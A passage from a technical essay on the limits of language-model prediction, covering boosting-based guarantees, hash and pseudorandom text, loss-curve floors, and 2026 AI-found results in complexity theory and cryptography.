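A model can learn many regularities in the rest of the text. Cao and Vempala's main theorem, which concerns tests that inspect k tokens at a time, guarantees that minimising log loss captures every regularity that a small enough test can check, provided the model has enough time to compute. A test's advantage is how much more often it flags the model's continuations than real ones.

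The procedure of training larger and larger networks until the loss almost stops falling needs only two sizes, with a probability of at least 90%. If ε is the largest acceptable advantage, the size of the resulting network is at most a constant times

(k²/ε⁴) × (size of the test + k),

however long the documents are. Nobody has to build the tests, or even know what they are.

The proof uses boosting, which improves a model by using a test that detects its mistakes. Suppose a model completes "7 × 8 =" and gives the correct answer a probability of 60%. A test that checks the multiplication flags 40% of the model's answers and none of the answers in real text, so its advantage α is 0.4. The improved model multiplies the probability of every flagged continuation by e^(−α), which is 0.67 here, and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. The probability of the correct answer rises to 69%, and the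 loss on it falls from 0.74 bits to 0.53. The theorem guarantees a smaller reduction of α²/4 in natural-log units, or 0.06 bits.

In a long text, a window starts at every token, and the model can't reweight overlapping windows independently. Cao and Vempala therefore divide the windows into k sets, so that no two windows in the same set overlap, and reweight the set with the largest advantage. This reduces the guaranteed saving per token from α²/4 to α²/4k.

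The last step removes the need to know the test. The improved model is also a recurrent network, only slightly larger than the original. If the best network of one size fails some test by more than ε, the best network of the next size must have a loss at least ε²/4k lower per token. For text made of bits, uniform guessing has a loss of 0.69 in natural-log units, and loss can't fall below zero. With ε = 0.1 and k = 10, each drop is at least 0.00025, so at most about 2,770 sizes can be followed by such a drop. The procedure picks its starting size at random from a range at least ten times as long, so it has at least a 90% chance of picking a size whose best network fails no test by more than ε.

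A simpler result in the same paper limits the advantage of every test, however large or slow. If a model's excess loss is 0.01 natural-log units per token, no test of ten tokens can have an advantage above √(10 × 0.01/2), or 22%. This result is harder to use than the main theorem, which only requires comparing the losses of two models, because nobody knows a model's excess loss on real text.

### Why this doesn't make factoring easy

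The theorem is consistent with the hardness of factoring because it allows the model an enormous running time, which comes from the boosting step.

On the page about 5561, the four digits 6783 identify the two primes, 67 and 83. To reweight the first digit, the model needs a count of the continuations beginning with each digit that would pass the test. The construction gets this count by checking all 10,000 four-digit strings, so the boosted model finds the factors by trying every possible answer. If every string starts out equally likely, ten rounds of reweighting raise the probability of 6783 from 0.01% to 52%.

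With two 100-digit primes there are 10²⁰⁰ strings to try, far more than trial division would need. Each round of boosting also multiplies the running time, by about 10,250 for a window of ten bits, so a hundred rounds multiply it by about 10⁴⁰¹. The network can stay small because it reuses the same nodes.

Cao and Vempala think exponential time is unavoidable for some texts, including lists of numbers with their prime factors. For others, a shortcut such as dynamic programming, which reuses the results of smaller calculations, might replace the full enumeration. The theorem therefore covers what small networks can represent when running time hardly matters. Today's transformers do a fixed amount of computation per token, and no such guarantee applies to them.

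The proof still suggests that a model with limited time should learn to pass tests that need little lookahead and keep failing those that need a long search. On pages with 100-digit primes, the model can predict the wording, the order of the primes and their approximate size without a search. If the 200-digit product begins with 98, for example, each prime must begin with 98 or 99, because if one were smaller, the other would need more than 100 digits. This reduces the loss on the first two digits of the smaller prime from about 6 bits to at most 1, but the other 98 digits still add more than 300 bits.

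### Falling back on likely text

Models also rely on simpler regularities when the exact rule is easy. The best-known evidence is from *Embers of autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), which tested five language models on 11 tasks. One was the shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, FGNL becomes STAY. Decoding takes one small step per letter, and the procedure is the same whether or not the message is a likely sentence.

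GPT-4 decoded 51% of shift-cipher messages correctly when they were likely sentences and 13% when they were unlikely. When it had to reverse a list of words, its accuracy was 97% if the answer was a likely sentence and 53% if it wasn't. GPT-4 also did much better with common shifts than with rare ones. A shift of 13, for example, is over 100 times more common on the internet than a shift of 12.

We would expect these errors from a good predictor with an unreliable decoder. Suppose the decoder narrows a word down to two candidates and favours the correct one by 9 to 1. If the correct word is also 20 times more common in that context, the combined odds in its favour are 180 to 1. If it is 20 times less common, the odds are 9 to 20, and the predictor gives it a probability of only 31%. Weighing the evidence this way gives the lowest average loss because most encrypted messages on the internet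 decode to ordinary sentences, but it fails on the messages least like ordinary text.

McCoy and colleagues used plain requests that did not ask for worked steps, which they note can raise accuracy substantially. They claim that unlikely answers are harder for these models, not impossible. Their figures are for GPT-4 in 2023 and are no guide to what current models can do.

When a message is encrypted with a strong cipher, the model can't decode it and has to predict the plaintext from context alone, as in Christiano's encrypted game. If the message is a routine letter, most of its words are still easy to predict.

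### Wrong answers in the right form

A model that has learned everything it feasibly can about hash pages will still write false ones. Prompted with the hash of an unknown four-digit PIN, a model that can't search gives each of the 10,000 PINs about the same probability, and sampling picks one. The printed PIN is wrong 99.99% of the time but looks just like a correct one. This is a simple case of hallucination, a fluent statement that is false.

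The probabilities are reasonable for a model that can't do the search. They are spread over 10,000 possible answers, which accurately reflects how little the model can work out. Printing a single answer discards that information.

Training on log loss doesn't teach the model to write "I don't know" here. If every hash in the training text precedes a real PIN, reserving 1% of the probability for "I don't know" raises the model's loss by 0.0145 bits per page. Later training can change this, depending on how developers score the answers. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn zero, even a guess with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". If a wrong answer loses a point instead, guessing has the higher expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50%.

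Giving the wrong input for a hash differs from misremembering a date or a name, because no amount of further reading would supply the answer when the input is a random 128-bit string. The error is very easy to catch, though, since a model that can run code can hash its answer and compare the result with the hash on the page.

### Totals can be predictable when details are not

Some facts about an infeasible computation are easy to predict without doing it. Suppose a page prints the hash of a random 128-bit seed, then reports the number of ones in the million bits that a pseudorandom generator produces from that seed. The seed determines the count exactly, so a predictor with unlimited compute has no loss on it. A feasible predictor can't recover the seed, but it can still do better than treating every count from zero to a million as equally likely.

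A million coin flips give about 500,000 heads, with a standard deviation of 500. The number of ones in a million of the generator's bits must have nearly the same distribution, because otherwise counting them would be an efficient test that breaks the generator. The feasible predictor therefore has a loss of 11.0 bits on the count, compared with 19.9 bits for uniform guessing. If the page reports only whether the count is between 498,500 and 501,500, the answer is yes 99.7% of the time and the average loss is 0.03 bits.

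The same argument covers every summary that is efficient to compute. Because the string's details are as unpredictable as coin flips, its totals and averages can be predicted as well as those of coin flips. But some summaries aren't helpful. Whether the count is odd or even remains uncertain by a full bit, because changing any one digit changes the answer.

This matters for the claim that prediction forces discovery, because a model could predict the counts as well as any feasible predictor without learning anything about the generator. It would only need to learn how coin flips behave. The small networks trained on rule 54 seem to have done something similar when they learned how gliders collide before learning the rule itself.

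### How much of ordinary text is out of reach

Nobody has measured how much of ordinary text follows rules that no feasible predictor can use. Hashes followed by their inputs are surely rare. Other random-looking strings are more common, but most are hard to predict for different reasons. Many software projects, for example, contain files that list a SHA-256 checksum for every package they use. A checksum is easy to compute from the package, but the package isn't in the file. If the package wasn't in the training data either, a predictor can only guess the checksum, even with unlimited computation, unless the rest of the text determines the package's contents.

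Strings like these can noticeably raise the loss. One 256-bit checksum per 100,000 tokens adds 0.003 bits per token for a model that hasn't memorised it, and one per 1,000 tokens adds 0.26. The lowest possible loss on a collection of code therefore depends a good deal on how many such strings it contains.

Comparing models over time gives better evidence about the rest. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI* (Faisal, 2026) reports some of the losses that Pachocki published for OpenAI's models on held-out code: about 0.99 nats per token for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model. In bits, the loss fell from about 1.43 to 1.10 per token. The recent model removed about 23% of GPT-3.5's loss on this code, so at least that share was neither entropy nor infeasible structure.

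An improvement proves that some structure was feasible to learn, so at most the other 1.10 bits are out of reach for that code. The true figure may be much lower, because a failure to improve doesn't prove that the remaining structure is infeasible to learn.

### The floor of the loss curve

A developer cannot tell how much of the remaining loss is entropy by watching where the loss curve levels off. Suppose a developer trains the same network on two collections of a million pages each, one made of coin flips and one in which a pseudorandom generator has expanded a new 128-bit seed into each page. If the loss curves differed noticeably, training the network and comparing the curves would be an efficient test for telling the generator's output from coin flips. No such test exists if the generator is secure, so the curves must look the same at every feasible scale. Both would then level off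 at the entropy of the coin flips, even though the generator's pages have only 128 bits of entropy each.

The level at which a loss curve flattens is at best an estimate of the time-bounded entropy for the kind of model being trained. Researchers often extrapolate the curve by fitting a constant plus a term that shrinks with more training. The constant includes both the text's entropy and any structure that the models in the fit would never learn. Comparing forward and backward models shows that the worse of the two has some excess loss, but it doesn't set an upper limit on the excess of either.

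A curve can also level off long before it reaches any floor. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's record shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. Someone extrapolating from those models might have put the floor for this code near 0.9. The loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3. Cotra and Denain place the start of the much faster fall in February 2026.

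The reason for the change is disputed. The pseudonymous writer gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years and then applied two years of ordinary research progress at once. If so, the flat stretch resulted from what OpenAI was doing and is not evidence about the code. gw doesn't claim this is definitely true but regards it as the explanation that any alternative must improve on.

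Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI tested the models on a small amount of code, and that the loss figures may not be corrected for a change of tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. A file that takes 360 bits to predict has a loss of 1.2 bits per token if it is split into 300 tokens, but 1.33 if it is split into 270, although the model predicts the file equally well. An uncorrected change could therefore have hidden some progress before 2026 and made the later acceleration look larger than it was. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the whole shape of the curve may be an artifact of measurement, but Mowshowitz doubts this.

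If the loss kept falling by 0.156 a year from 0.76, it would reach zero in just under five years. Loss can't reach zero on code that has any entropy, so the decline must slow before then. The slowdown alone won't show whether the cause is a lack of structure left to learn, too little computation or inadequate training methods.

The average loss also doesn't identify what a model has learned. According to Faisal, Pachocki writes that transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity began to emerge at losses below about 0.8. Mowshowitz quotes a comment by Yudkowsky that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Rare abilities are especially hard to see in an average. In the corpus with one unrecoverable passage per 100,000 pages, a model that learned to recover all such passages would lower its loss by only a millionth of a bit per token. At the pace of OpenAI's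 models since February, an improvement of that size takes a little over two minutes.

Researchers who have the hidden inputs can separate entropy from structure that is infeasible to recover. Placing the seed before pseudorandom text lowers the model's loss on that text, while placing an unrelated random number before a series of coin flips does not lower the loss on the flips. This test works for sources that researchers build themselves, but nobody has a complete record of the hidden inputs behind ordinary text.

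## How secure the assumption of hardness is

The limits on predicting hash pages, pseudorandom text and codes made with a secret key all assume that one-way functions exist. Nobody has proved this, and a proof would also settle whether P = NP, that is, whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Lance Fortnow, Computational Complexity, 2026) calls P versus NP the biggest open problem in mathematics now that the Riemann hypothesis has been proved.

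### Five possible worlds

If P = NP, there are no one-way functions. Suppose a page contains f(x), where x has 128 bits, and a predictor has to find an input that gives this output. The first step is to determine whether any such input begins with 0. A proposed input is easy to check, so this problem is in NP, and if P = NP an efficient algorithm can solve it. The result fixes the first bit, and the remaining bits can be found the same way, keeping the earlier ones fixed. This gives a complete input after 128 steps, whereas brute force takes about 2¹²⁷ attempts.

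The reverse is not known to follow. P ≠ NP means only that, for some problem in NP, every efficient algorithm fails on some cases. Those cases might be too rare to matter, or it might be infeasible to produce them together with their solutions. A hash page needs a problem that is hard nearly every time and whose answer the generator already has. In 1995 the complexity theorist Russell Impagliazzo named five possibilities.

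| World | What is true there | Can efficient predictors come close to the entropy of efficiently generated text? |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P = NP | Yes |
| Heuristica | P ≠ NP, but hard cases are too rare to find efficiently | Yes |
| Pessiland | Hard cases are easy to find, but not together with their solutions | Yes |
| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but public-key encryption doesn't | Not always |
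| Cryptomania | Public-key encryption exists | Not always |

The "yes" in the first three rows comes from the result that Arnon and colleagues credit to Impagliazzo and Levin. A proof of P ≠ NP would rule out only Algorithmica. In Pessiland, people could write puzzles that nobody could solve, not even the people who wrote them, but hash pages would still be predictable.

A proof that P = NP might also have no practical effect. An algorithm that took n¹⁰⁰ steps would be efficient by the usual definition, but for n = 128 it would take 2⁷⁰⁰ steps, far more than trying every input would take. In *AI's assault on the impossible* (Basu and Sabin, 2026), Nicky Mouha, a former cryptographer at the US standards agency NIST, says that if P = NP, almost all cryptography would be breakable in theory, though not necessarily in practice.

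### When one function fails

If somebody found a fast way to invert SHA-256, the standard hash page would stop being a good example, but the theorems would still hold. A longer hash might restore the example. If the attack exploited SHA-256's design, a hash with a different design would work.

Leonid Levin constructed a function that is one-way if any function is. It takes a program and some data as input, runs the program on the data for a limited number of steps, and outputs the program and the result. If one-way functions exist, some short program computes one within the step limit, and random inputs contain that program often enough that no efficient algorithm can invert Levin's function on nearly all inputs. Running many copies side by side turns it into an ordinary one-way function. It is impractical, but it means that no list of broken schemes shows that hard-to-predict pages don't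 exist.

AI systems added to that list in 2026. In July, Anthropic published two attacks found by its model Claude Mythos. One is on the signature scheme HAWK, and the other improves on earlier attacks on a version of the AES cipher with fewer rounds than the standard one. The cryptographer Matthew Green discusses both in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026).

Pages of prime factors are as easy to repair as hash pages. If it became feasible to factor numbers of one length, the pages could use longer primes, which would work unless factoring turned out to be easy in general.

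### The hypotheses that fell in October

In October 2026, AI systems refuted three widely believed hypotheses about how long certain problems take to solve. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three of n given integers add up to zero. A well-known method takes about n² steps, and the hypothesis was that no method could lower the exponent. The all-pairs shortest paths problem asks for the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points, and the corresponding exponent was 3. Alman and Vassilevska Williams wrote up faster methods from Anthropic in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (2026). *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Bill Gasarch, Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the new exponents as 1.9992 and 2.9995.

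Ignoring constant factors, the new method for 3SUM saves about 1.6% of the steps on a list of a billion integers. The list would need about 10¹²⁵⁰ integers for the saving to reach 90%. Even a much larger saving would not affect ordinary cryptography, because both problems already had polynomial-time algorithms, and a one-way function has to resist every polynomial-time algorithm.

A weaker kind of one-way function does depend on exponents like these. *Hardness Self-Amplification in Linear Algebra and Fine-Grained Cryptography* (2026) defines a fine-grained one-way function by giving the honest user one time limit and the attacker a larger one. If generating a page took n steps and predicting it took n², a page with n = 1,000,000 would take a million steps to write and a trillion to predict. Lowering the attacker's exponent to 1.9992 would hardly change that. Gasarch suggests a new conjecture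 that 3SUM takes at least about n^1.5 steps.

The third refutation came closer to cryptography. The 3-SAT problem asks whether any setting of n true-or-false variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three of them. It is NP-complete, so an efficient algorithm for it would prove P = NP. The exponential time hypothesis was that every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps, for some constant c above zero. OpenAI's algorithm needs

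2^O(n log log n / √(log n))

steps, apart from a polynomial factor. This eventually falls below 2^(cn) for every c, but it is still far above any polynomial.

Fortnow points out in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the algorithm gives nothing new for many other problems in NP, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables. The same is true of hashes, since writing SHA-256 as a 3-SAT problem takes tens of thousands of variables. With 30,000 variables and the hidden constant set to 1, the bound is about 2³⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps, compared with 2¹²⁸ for trying every input. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that the algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, so it can't speed up any computation that fits in a computer.

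### The November proofs and P ≠ NP

The next major results were proofs that something is hard. For a 2 × 2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For an n × n matrix, both are sums of n! products. A shortcut makes the determinant easy to compute, but nobody has found one for the permanent. Leslie Valiant conjectured in the 1970s that no polynomial number of additions and multiplications is enough to compute the permanent, a statement known as VP ≠ VNP.

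On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of the conjecture, with computer-checkable code. Aaronson (2026) compares the two in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. Anthropic's proof shows that computing the permanent of an n-by-n matrix takes at least 2^Ω((log n)^(4/3)) operations. OpenAI's proof gives a weaker bound, with the exponent 5/4 in place of 4/3. The best known method takes about 2ⁿ operations. If the hidden constant is set to 1, Anthropic's bound is n² at 256 rows, which is the number of entries in the matrix, and reaches n³ at 134 million rows. It eventually exceeds every polynomial, as the conjecture requires.

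These proofs cover only methods that add and multiply. The attacks that matter for a hash are ordinary programs, which can also inspect individual bits, and researchers can prove very little about those. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) notes that nobody has proved that any problem in NP needs circuits that grow faster than linearly with the size of the input.

Experts disagree about how soon P ≠ NP might be proved. Aaronson lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after the refutation of the exponential time hypothesis, then raised it to 96% after the November proofs. A day later, he wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that a proof of P ≠ NP felt "not far" for the first time. Fortnow also believes that P ≠ NP, but he does not expect to live to see a proof by a human or a machine, because there are no good approaches. One reader replied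 on Computational Complexity that AI may soon do the equivalent of centuries of mathematical research in months, so Fortnow is in effect predicting centuries of failure. This is a good objection to any firm forecast. But even if Aaronson is right, a proof would not rule out that we live in Heuristica or Pessiland, where hash pages are predictable.

### The NSA's advisory and the rumours

In the same post, Aaronson said that several reliable sources had made him "virtually certain" that AI companies were holding back one or more cryptographic "bombshells". He was much less sure what they were and did not want to spread unverified rumours.

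Part of this soon received official support. At the start of December, the US National Security Agency (NSA) advised operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces the statement, which says that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of "some cryptographic systems currently in use" but doesn't name the systems. Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, said he had been briefed and advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves is affected. Government agencies said in a joint statement, quoted in EconoTimes' *NSA Urges National Security Systems to Shift to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), that recent advances were not an "immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography. There is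 therefore now official support for the existence of undisclosed results, but any account of what they are is still rumour.

RSA and elliptic curves are both used for public-key cryptography. If factoring became easy, pages of large prime factors would become predictable and Christiano's rock-paper-scissors player would have to use another cipher, but hash pages would be just as hard to predict. If every form of public-key encryption were broken, we would be living in Minicrypt. Green, quoted in Willison (2026), gives this as one of two cases in which now would not be the best time for AI to get good at breaking codes. Pseudorandom text and the factory's secret check codes would still work in Minicrypt, but Kearns and Valiant's argument about unlimited examples would fail because it needs public-key encryption.

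The replacements have also come under attack. Some post-quantum standards rely on module lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions with extra algebraic structure. Anthropic found a quantum algorithm that solves certain module-lattice problems in n^O(log n) steps when one of the two size parameters is fixed. If the exponent were exactly log₂ n, the algorithm would take 2⁶⁴ steps for n = 256, the value in the standards. The real number of steps is vastly higher, and CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of outside cryptographers, estimates that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would fall far short. Anthropic reported no better attack by ordinary computers on mainstream lattice schemes, and some of its other results strengthen the case for lattices without the extra structure.

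CIRG recommends designing systems so that individual schemes can be replaced quickly. One would repair a hash page the same way, by replacing its hash function. This works as long as some one-way function remains to switch to, and no result published so far suggests that none will.

### What each view would lose

If somebody proved that one-way functions don't exist, Yudkowsky's hash example would fail as a claim about what is feasible in principle. Prediction could still take much more computation than generation, though, because a predictor that takes n¹⁰ steps on a page generated in n steps still counts as efficient. His examples from news and science don't rely on cryptography, so they would be unaffected.

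If the hardness assumption turned out to be false, Christiano and Kulveit's arguments would lose very little. They argue that we can infer little about what training produces from how hard perfect prediction is, and this would still be true if perfect prediction were easy. Parity, for example, is easy to learn by Gaussian elimination, but ordinary gradient descent fails on it, and the theorem about its weak training signals needs no cryptographic assumption. Similarly, an efficient predictor for every hash page might exist without any training run finding it.

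If the hardness assumption were false, Finzi and colleagues' definitions would still stand, but some of their theorems would lose their premise. For an efficiently generated text, the entropy seen by an observer with a large enough polynomial time limit could no longer greatly exceed the true entropy, though the two could still differ under a fixed limit. Their definition also uses the best program that exists, whether or not anyone has found it. Discovering a fast attack on a hash would therefore not change the time-bounded entropy of old hash pages, but it would show that people had overestimated it.

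### How the AI systems found these results

In the published accounts, people chose a problem and a model worked on it directly. OpenAI gave its model a list of open problems, and it solved under 10% of them, according to Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026). Aaronson quotes three researchers who credit OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra with the main ideas behind a new algorithm for spanning trees, which they then checked and simplified. A proof checker could confirm many of the results. These accounts do not describe models learning to break ciphers by predicting ciphertext during training, which would be strong evidence that very hard prediction targets produce ability.

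These accounts leave open whether ciphertext in the training data contributed, and nobody seems to have tested this. But if a cipher is secure, a model can learn almost nothing from predicting its output. So far, training on raw output has worked only against weak generators and weakened ciphers.

Text about cryptography is a much more plausible source of the ability, because the loss falls a little each time the model understands a proof better. Later training and long reasoning on each problem probably matter a lot too, and public evidence doesn't separate their effects from those of prediction.

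In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow argues that AI is delivering many of the benefits people once expected from P = NP while leaving cryptography intact. He asks what P = NP would be good for besides breaking codes. If he is right, a model can become very good at science and mathematics without getting better at predicting the text after a hash.
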